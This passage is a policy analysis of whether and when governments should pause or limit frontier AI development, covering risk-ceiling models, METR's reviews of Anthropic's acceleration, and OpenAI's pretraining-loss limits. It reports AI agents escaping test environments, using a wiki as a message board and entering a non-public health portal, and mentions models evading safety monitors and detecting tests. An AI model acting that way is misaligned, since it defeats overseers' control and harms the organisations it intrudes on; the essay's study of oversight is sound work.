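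Gans gives some support to the emphasis on resilience. Investment in limiting harm works as insurance. The better society can cope with harm, the less it needs to learn about AI through either rapid adoption or delay.

Evidence from 2026 weakens part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, and how fast a company improves its own models doesn't depend on how fast other organisations adopt them. Slow adoption also gives little protection against agents that attack other systems while their developer is still testing them. But a doubling doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. As late as June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo thought we were perhaps "still some distance from warranting any policy action".

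If the sceptics are right, a 14-day wait does little harm, while long waits or a strict cap could needlessly delay useful technology. The sceptics' preferred policies also overlap with Amodei's. Risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators would mainly give governments better information, although the testers could also block a model. The two sides disagree mainly over whether to add a speed limit and capability thresholds before governments have that information.

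However, governments that want to reduce uncertainty before acting need to start early. Evaluators need time to gain access, learn how a company works and measure its normal pace before they can recognise a change. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR could not measure the change precisely. If governments send evaluators in only once progress is clearly accelerating, the results may come too late to use.

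## The case for early, forceful restriction of AI development

If evidence about AI can arrive too late to use, a government might do better to restrict development before the danger is clear, much as a central bank near the lower bound cuts rates before a slump. This insurance argument has four premises:

- Beyond some level of capability, AI could do harm that nobody can undo.
- AI may reach that level before there is clear evidence of the danger.
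- Restrictions work better if they start early.
- If the alarm proves false, people can lift the restriction and recover most of what they gave up.

### How well the premises hold

Nobody has observed an irreversible AI disaster, so the evidence for the first premise is indirect. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments, used a German wiki as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare portal in Australia. OpenAI has since warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. These incidents show that capable agents can get past the limits people set for them, but the damage was small.

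Estimates of the risk differ widely. The AI Futures Project's worked example puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development goes at full speed. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also cites a forecasting group's figure of 25% by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. The insurance argument can work at any of these figures, provided that delay actually lowers the risk. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calculates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points.

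The second premise holds if AI progress accelerates sharply. In Gan's scenario, the monthly risk at full speed rises from about 0.5% to 70% in eighteen months. Governments rarely act that quickly. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello. A government could plan to act once AI can fully automate software engineering, but the AI Futures Project warns that it might change its mind, or that AI might pass more dangerous milestones before people agree that it has passed this one. The premise is much weaker if progress is slow, because there is more time for evidence to accumulate.

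The third premise is plausible as a claim about control, since restrictions will become less effective as chips and methods spread. But time gained early isn't necessarily the most useful. The AI Futures Project would rather slow AI development later, when more capable models can help with safety research.

### Making promises about safety research that may not work

How much early action is enough depends on safety productivity, which nobody has measured. This is a case of multiplier uncertainty, and Brainard's formula would treat it as a reason to do less. Gan reaches the opposite conclusion, because the regulator in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* has to make two promises:

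- The danger never exceeds a cap of about 5% a month across three frontier companies.
- No level of capability arrives more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that a rival can't take the lead.

Both promises must hold even if safety research turns out to be as unproductive as the regulator thinks possible. As in Gan's model of pause agreements, development at full speed takes 18 months from the automation of software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. Gan then works out what the promises require:

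1. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Bringing it down to the cap means halving the danger about 5.8 times.
2. With all compute devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity. Reaching the cap therefore takes at least 17.2 months.
3. The full-speed period of 18 months plus the permitted delay of 12 gives the companies 30 months.
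4. If safety research is only 57% as productive as assumed, reaching the cap takes all 30 months. If it is any less productive, no rule can keep both promises.

Thirty months of pure safety research would leave no compute for building the stronger models, so a workable plan needs somewhat higher productivity. In Gan's plan, companies do only safety research for 12 months, then follow the full-speed path a year late. Their compute quadruples during that year, so capabilities research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research.

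Under this plan, both promises hold if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. At that level, the total chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed under the original assumptions. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years because they get no service for the first 30 months.

| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for | Can it keep both promises? | Safety research before development resumes | Five-year services given up |
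|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% of the assumed value | No | – | – |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | – | – |
| 69% | Yes | 12 months | 13% |
| 100% | Yes | 7.5 months | 4.1% |

The regulator that is less sure how productive safety research is needs more of that research at the start. It also has more to gain from evidence, since ruling out low productivity would cut the service customers give up by about two thirds.

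Gan acknowledges that the inputs are judgments rather than estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the 12-month limit come from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, the group's guess at what its own preferred system could achieve. The scenario assumes that a pause works, so it can't be used as evidence that one does. The result also depends heavily on the starting risk. If that risk were 10%, with the same cap and productivity, the final model would be only about four times over the cap, and six months of full safety effort could be enough.

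The plan also relies on early lessons remaining useful for later models. If half of those lessons lost their value as AI advanced, the plan would work only if safety research were more productive than Gan assumes.

Gan tests the timing separately, using a 12-month pause that moves only the compute for capabilities research into safety. Suppose half the knowledge fades and safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve. Starting the pause in month 9 is then best and leaves a 27% risk, but starting at once leaves only 30%. Waiting too long can be much worse. In the original version of the scenario, a pause that starts after about month 17 increases the risk, because the existing model is already very dangerous. A regulator who is unsure of the best moment should therefore lean towards starting early.

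### How a guarantee reverses Brainard's advice

Requiring a guarantee accounts for much of the difference from Brainard. In Brainard's running example, the gap is 10 and each unit of policy reduces it by one unit on average. The table compares the response that minimizes the expected penalty with the smallest response that guarantees a remaining gap of at most 2.

| Effect of each unit of policy | Brainard's response | Response needed for the guarantee |
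|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 10 | 8 |
| 0.5 or 1.5, equally likely | 8 | 16 |
| 0.25 or 1.75, equally likely | 6.4 | 32 |
| 0 or 2, equally likely | 5 | No response is enough |

The problem and the tool are the same in both columns. When there is greater doubt about the tool's effect, Brainard's policymaker uses it less, because he worries about overshooting as well as undershooting. A policymaker who needs a guarantee uses it more, because the guarantee must hold even if the tool has the weakest effect it might have, and overshooting doesn't count against it.

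The choice matters just as much when the danger is a catastrophe. In the earlier example based on Bostrom's argument, where AI carried a 10% risk and each year of safety research cut the remaining risk by 64%, a three-year delay was best. If safety research is equally likely to be half as productive or one and a half times as productive, that delay is still best on average. But a regulator who must guarantee a risk of no more than 1% needs a delay of about 2.3 years if the 64% figure is certain, and 4.5 years if research might be only half as productive.

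A regulator could reasonably want a guarantee, because nobody can put a well-founded probability on low productivity, and good results elsewhere can't make up for human extinction. But the recommended policy then depends heavily on the lowest productivity the regulator chooses to consider, which is the usual weakness of worst-case planning.

Gan's guarantee is also weaker than it sounds because it limits only the danger in each month, not the total. If the danger stayed at the cap for 30 months, the total risk would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The 8% figure is much lower because Gan's plan keeps the danger well below the cap most of the time.

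### The AI Futures Project's case for a pause

In August 2026, some members of the AI Futures Project thought starting aggressive restrictions immediately was clearly a good idea, while others expected little or no net benefit. By December the group was calling for a pause. Lifland, replying to Amodei on its behalf, argued that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the US was serious about an international slowdown. The US should then try very hard to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland argued, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the US looked for other ways to slow China down.

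Amodei, who opposes a pause, thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland reads this as implying that a slowdown within the US would probably be enough, though Amodei doesn't say so outright. Lifland expects the safety work to take far longer than America's lead, so China would have to slow down too. Larsen and Dean have similar doubts about their own proposal to cap research compute. They think the year it might gain would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want to use it to set up something more durable.

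Disagreement about whether the US can do enough alone may depend as much on how large people think the risk is as on how hard they think safety research is. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, cutting a 75% risk to 1% would take about 21 months with all compute devoted to safety, longer than the year or so China would need to catch up if the US stopped. Cutting a 10% risk to 1% would take about ten months, just within that time.

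### Falling behind a rival as a second danger

The fourth premise, that people can undo a false alarm, may fail if a rival takes the lead during the restriction. A central bank can insure against a slump because it can deal with inflation later if the slump never comes. With AI, restricting and not restricting both carry nonlinear risks, and the harm might be permanent either way. A pause makes it less likely that the leading country loses control of its own AI, but more likely that an authoritarian government gains a decisive advantage or that a less careful developer builds the dangerous system first.

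According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, American companies and policymakers worry that a unilateral slowdown would give the lead in AI to China, whose freely downloadable models are catching up.

Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be less hopeless than a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. In one example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing is the better choice if the rival is going to rush, but if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so it is usually better to hold back as well.

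This leaves open how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back. Suppose a world led by your country is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. If neither side rushes and humanity survives, the outcome is worth the average of a world led by your country and one led by the rival. Assume that your country wins the race if it rushes.

| Value of a world led by the rival | How likely the rival must be to hold back for holding back to be better |
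|---|---|
| 0 | Rushing is always better |
| 20 | 91% |
| 50 | 63% |
| 80 | 37% |

So people who agree on every risk in this example can still disagree about a pause if they differ on how bad a win by the rival would be.

There is only weak evidence that China and the US would both hold back. Shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts didn't expect a deal and that neither leader seemed interested in one. The White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help in a crisis, but it wouldn't slow AI development.

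The leading country doesn't have to decide everything in advance, though. It can pause for a few months and resume if its rival doesn't respond, which is roughly Lifland's plan. The harm from a false alarm is limited as long as the pause is shorter than the lead. But the rival could keep negotiating while it catches up, so the leader would need to decide beforehand how much of its lead to risk.

Parrack thinks the US has more room to slow down than a lead of a few months suggests, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. It could match the Chinese company's pace with less than 30% of its compute and use the rest for other things. The advantage would disappear if China pooled the compute of four such companies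 and the US couldn't do the same. The argument supports slowing down more than stopping, since a company that does no research gets no benefit from more compute.

According to Mowshowitz, Amodei takes a similar position. He thinks the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways, and he supports three bills with that aim.

Some measures, such as better security to make it harder for a rival to steal models, reduce one danger without adding to the other. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers taking compute for safety research from customers instead of from capabilities research, so that every new capability still arrives on time. If companies do most of this early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. Customers lose 11.5% of their services over the 18 months. This early,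 forceful action doesn't slow AI development, but it leaves a very large risk if the higher starting figure is right.

An international agreement could deal with both dangers at once, but it might also concentrate power, because someone has to enforce the restrictions on everyone else. This is one of Carlsmith's main worries about international restrictions.

### If the alarm is false

If AI was never going to be dangerous, a pause delays medical advances and economic growth for nothing. It could also set off a financial crash. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that about a third of the country's wealth is in those shares.

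A government can limit this damage by letting companies keep serving customers. The AI Futures Project's stopgap pause would devote all compute to serving customers, which would protect companies' income, but they would learn less about safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed during such a pause, and at 2.7 times its usual speed if all compute goes to safety research. This kind of pause therefore does the least economic damage if the alarm is false, but unless it leads to an agreement, it is also the least useful if the alarm is real.

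Rushing development can also waste time. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks.

Grace thinks a stop is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, while wolajacy thinks restarting would be difficult. But even on wolajacy's account, chips would keep improving, which suggests a mistaken pause could cause a long delay but probably not a permanent one.

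The overhang that builds up during a pause could also make the restart too fast. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 12-month pause at the start would still lower the total risk by about five percentage points, even if safety research achieved nothing, because companies would later spend less time with each dangerous model. The same pause would raise the risk if it started after about month 13. But Gan assumes that each advance in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. If people test less carefully when they hurry, an early pause could raise the risk too.

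Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. One remedy is to lift the restriction only partly. In Gan's plan, capabilities research gets only an eighth of companies' compute, so they return to the normal pace of progress rather than a faster one. Carlsmith also wants restrictions to continue at each new level of capability, instead of a single pause followed by the same race as before.

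A false alarm may make the next warning harder to believe. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe this year and, if none happens, a 30% chance next year, and that a pause in either year would prevent that year's catastrophe. A government that waits has an 80% chance of winning support for a pause next year. If it pauses now and nothing seems to happen, that chance falls to 50%. The total risk over the two years is 15% with the early pause and 15.4% without it, so the lost support cancels almost all of the early pause's benefit. If the chance fell to 40% instead, the early pause would raise the total risk to 18%.

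In this example, the early pause always prevents a catastrophe if one was coming, but the public can't tell whether it did. Carlsmith warns that poorly judged restrictions could lead to a backlash without making anyone safer. The AI Futures Project argues that acting early can make later action easier, because it sets a precedent and gives officials practice. That probably applies more to a modest limit that most people hardly notice than to a pause that causes share prices to crash.

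## Small steps with an agreed trigger for stronger action

Governments could slow AI a little now, build the means to impose a pause, and commit in advance to imposing one if a specified warning sign appears. Powell's 2018 advice to central banks also treated small moves as normal and forceful ones as exceptions, but it left officials to judge when an exception applied. With an agreed trigger, governments would decide beforehand what justifies stronger action.

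Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI progress accelerates out of control, which does 100 units of harm unless a pause comes first. A pause does 10 units of harm whenever it happens, and a modest limit does 1.

| Policy | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Modest limit only | 21 |
| Pause now | 10 |
| Modest limit, then a pause at a perfect sign | 3 |
| The same, but the sign catches 80% of runaways and gives a false alarm in 10% of other cases | 7.4 |
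| The same, but the sign catches only 60% | 11 |

With these numbers, the trigger is better than an immediate pause only if it produces a timely pause in at least about two thirds of the cases that need one. That requires a measurable sign, enough time to act after it appears, and a government that keeps its promise. Because the chances multiply, if the sign appears in time in 80% of cases and the government acts on it 80% of the time, only 64% of runaways lead to a timely pause, and pausing now is slightly better. But if a pause does 30 units of harm instead of 10, even the sign that catches 60% of runaways is better than either alternative. So part of the disagreement about triggers is about how much harm a pause would do.

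Rival countries and companies also have to believe the promise. If they expect the first country to back out, rivals have little reason to prepare their own restrictions, and companies have less reason to improve their safeguards early. The temptation to back out will be greatest when the trigger is reached, because that is when a lead in AI is most valuable. A law passed in advance would be more believable than a company's promise. It might also be easier to pass than an immediate pause, since people who doubt that AI will run away expect the trigger never to be reached. But a binding promise can also hold policymakers to a policy that no longer fits. The Fed's 2020 promise of low rates, for example, probably delayed its response to inflation in 2021.

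### Noisy indicators

Someone watching for runaway AI may be uncertain about the current state, including how large the problem is. Unlike Brainard's uncertainty about a policy tool's effect, this uncertainty adds the same amount to the expected penalty whatever one does. The best policy is therefore to estimate the problem as well as possible, applying any caution at that stage, and then respond to the estimate in full.

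In papers from 2001 and 2003, the economist Athanasios Orphanides showed that American officials had often relied on early estimates of economic slack that were later heavily revised. A policy rule that looks excellent with revised data can do badly with the data officials had at the time, and a better rule responds less to estimated slack. In 2004, the economist Eric Swanson added that when one indicator becomes noisier, policymakers should respond less to it and more to the others.

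Suppose a central bank's starting view is that the economy is neither overheating nor slack, with a variance of 9 around that view. Two indicators measure overheating, with unrelated errors that each have a variance of 9. The starting view and the two indicators are equally reliable, so each gets a third of the weight in the bank's estimate. If the variance of the first indicator's error rises to 36, its weight falls to 11%, and the other two weights rise to 44% each.

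| First indicator | Second indicator | Best response, both equally reliable | Best response, first one noisier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 6 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

In the last row, the bank does more because it trusts the first indicator less. This assumes that the two indicators' errors are unrelated. If both indicators always made the same error, the second would add no information, and two readings of 6 would justify a response of only 3.

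A trigger also needs a rule for how sure the government must be that the threshold has been crossed. Suppose a government wants to pause AI development if progress exceeds twice its normal pace, and its estimate of that multiple has a standard error of 0.25. If it relies on the best estimate, it acts when the estimate reaches 2. If it acts once there is a 20% chance that the true pace is above 2, it acts at about 1.8, or at about 1.6 if the standard error is 0.5. Under this rule, noisier data lead to earlier action and more false alarms. The 20% rule is reasonable only if failing to stop runaway progress is much worse than pausing unnecessarily.

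### What Anthropic published in June 2026

The fullest set of public indicators comes from Anthropic, which released internal data on how far Claude had taken over its research.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 | Shows who writes the code, not how fast research goes |
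| Code merged per engineer per day | Level of 2024 | 8 times as much in spring 2026 | Measures quantity, not quality |
| Researchers' own estimate of their output | What they would produce without AI | About 4 times as much in March 2026 | People tend to overestimate this |
| How much Claude speeds up a program that trains a small AI model | 3 times in May 2025 | 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on how inefficient the program was |
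| How often Claude suggests a better next step than the researcher took | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April 2026 | Covers only moments when the researcher went astray |

The last measure comes closest to research judgement, which Anthropic considers Claude's main remaining weakness. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions where a person had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the person's choice. On 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was judged better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% therefore shows that Claude has improved, but not that it has better judgement than the researchers.

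In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that more AI-written code shows the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap". The computer scientist Mark Riedl accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a share offering days earlier, which gave it a reason to make its technology sound powerful.

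### More code is not the same as faster progress

Engineers also plan, discuss and review, which AI may not speed up as much as coding. Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with the analysis, reasons that if this other work is a strict bottleneck and once took half of an engineer's time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise would then mean that AI speeds up the other work too, or that engineers now produce code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Anthropic has evidence of the second explanation. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

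Even a real speedup in researchers' labour produces a smaller speedup in AI progress. Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress speeds up only by the square root of the speedup in labour, and that algorithms are one of two drivers of capabilities. These assumptions imply roughly the following, before allowing for easy ideas running out.

| Speedup in research labour | Speedup in finding better algorithms | Speedup in overall AI progress |
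|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 to 2.2 times |

An eightfold increase in code could fit any of these rows, so the amount of code is a poor trigger, although it is useful as an early hint that something has changed. A direct measure of capabilities should get more weight.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

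Anthropic already has a written threshold for accelerated progress. As Cotra describes the policy in force since July 2026, the company crosses the threshold if capabilities are advancing at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, or if Anthropic expects them to. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration.

METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research is low. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, covered the company's February report. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but it found the report's evidence inadequate and relied instead on its own tests and months of public use.

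Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was how likely it was that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer they could choose was "<50%". Five people first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR also objected that the report ruled out only full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

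The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared in November and covered the August report. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who also works at METR but was not part of the investigation, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. That same week, Anthropic wrote in its share offering filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

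The data can't settle whether the speedup has reached the threshold of 2. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate that includes other companies' models, 1.4, may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are.

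How much this ambiguity matters depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. In the February report, if Anthropic became less confident that its model couldn't automate research, the consequence was a more comprehensive risk report. A false alarm would waste only some staff time, so the company can set that threshold low. A threshold that stops training would require better evidence, or a government willing to accept frequent false alarms.

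### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, could be a more precise sign. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures and argued for using the measure to compare companies and set shared safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

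Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. The proposed limits would hold until companies could monitor their models better. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes an example from the post of what would count, a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Unlike most others, the proposal therefore includes a condition for lifting the limits, but it doesn't name anyone to decide whether companies have met it.

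Loss is appealing as a warning sign because companies can measure it before a model's later training and can extrapolate it. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876. Falling from there to 0.70 would take eight years at the old pace and less than 14 months at the new one, and OpenAI's newest models have already made part of that drop. But the new trend is less than a year old. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Toby Ord worries that the bend in the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact.

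Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them:

- Loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and reward.
- Companies can shift the figure by changing how they train a model or format the test.
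- A limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

OpenAI's own models illustrate the first drawback. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

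A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss would also have been a poor trigger for most of the past few years. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

The second drawback can arise even if no company cheats. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and companies split text differently. If a passage contains 120 units of surprise, a model that splits it into 120 tokens has an average loss of 1 per token, and one that splits it into 150 has a loss of 0.8. Davidmanheim argues that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. This problem seems fixable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make one test for all companies, and measuring surprise per character instead of per token would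 remove the effect of how text is split.

Kaplan instead proposes three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention to how much of the development work AI does and how well people can monitor it.

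The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests, since Pachocki also wanted limits to use "other measurements" besides loss. The important disagreement is about whether further progress needs better pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. If so, AI progress could accelerate out of control without ever reaching a limit on loss. Loss also can't show whether AI is causing the acceleration, which matters because acceleration from a feedback loop is more likely to persist than acceleration from a single good idea. Kaplan's third measure addresses the cause directly, but it is the hardest to estimate.

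### When companies satisfy the measure without slowing down

A company that wants to keep going has a reason to hold down the number that sets off the trigger. Any resulting error is a downward bias, which averaging over more data doesn't remove. In the earlier example with two equally reliable indicators, suppose both should read 6 but a company gets the first one down to zero. A regulator who trusts both will respond with 2 instead of 4, while one who suspects the first and ignores it will respond with 3.

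Using several signs makes this harder, but the rule for combining them matters. Suppose three independent signs each catch a real acceleration 70% of the time and give a false alarm in 5% of quarters.

| The trigger goes off when | Real accelerations it catches | Quarters with a false alarm | Real accelerations it catches if a company suppresses one sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sign appears | 97% | 14% | 91% |
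| At least two signs appear | 78% | 0.7% | 49% |

A trigger that requires two signs of acceleration almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses half of all real accelerations if a company learns to suppress one of the signs. If one sign is enough, a false alarm is likely within about two years. A reasonable compromise would be to start an outside investigation and slightly tighten the existing limit after any one sign, but to require two for a pause.

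Kaplan's three measures wouldn't be fully independent, because all rely on access to the same companies. Each also has a weakness. According to Bot Mutiny, METR noted that Anthropic's models are increasingly reaching the top scores on the tests behind the capability index. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when people are testing them, so tests of whether they evade monitors may become less reliable just as they become more important. Halfway through METR's investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a regulator couldn't base a trigger on data that a company can withdraw.

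### When the sign comes too late

METR dates the start of the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025, but it published its estimate in November 2026. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because a change in pace shows up only after several new models. But METR's investigation alone took 11 weeks, which would take up nearly all of the last three months in Gan's scenario, when most of the danger falls.

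Waiting for public evidence would take longer still. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at released models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration became clear only with data on models Anthropic was using internally. So a trigger has to cover internal models, which only the companies can see unless the law gives others access.

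The right threshold for stronger action depends on how long it takes to measure the warning sign, decide and act. A government might, for example, want a pause to take effect before AI progress exceeds twice its normal pace.

| Time for the pace to double | Trigger needed if the response takes 6 months | Trigger needed if the response takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times normal | 1.8 times normal |
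| 6 months | 1.0 times normal | 1.6 times normal |
| 3 months | 0.5 times normal | 1.3 times normal |

If the pace doubles every six months and the response takes six months, the government has to act while progress still looks normal. If the pace doubles every three months instead, the mixed rule fails at any threshold, because the trigger would have to go off before any acceleration began. The government must then choose between an early pause and a modest limit that may not be enough. A faster response avoids this problem and allows a higher threshold, which reduces false alarms.

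### Preparing before the trigger

Legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue for building this capacity now, an approach they call "radical optionality." They argue that governments can invest heavily in being able to act on AI before deciding how strict they will eventually need to be. The table above shows why this capacity has value even if a pause never happens. A government that can respond in two months instead of six can wait longer for better evidence.

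The exchanges about Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's limits suggest that the capacity for stronger action should include auditors with access to internal models, a shared test that someone outside the companies is responsible for, an agency with legal authority to impose a pause, and a way for countries to check on one another. Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". It also warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that verification systems for other technologies took decades to build.

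A government that lacks auditors or legal authority can build them without delaying a modest limit. This preparation differs from the mistake of saving rate cuts for a real emergency, because the government doesn't yet have a tool to save.

An agency with the power to halt AI development could use it too early, or to favour some companies over others. Preparation can also become an excuse for not acting, because there is always more to prepare. Requiring a review of the modest limit every few months, whether or not the trigger has been met, would make this excuse harder to use.

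Some options also expire while governments prepare. Capacity that takes three years to build would have been no use in Gan's 18-month scenario.
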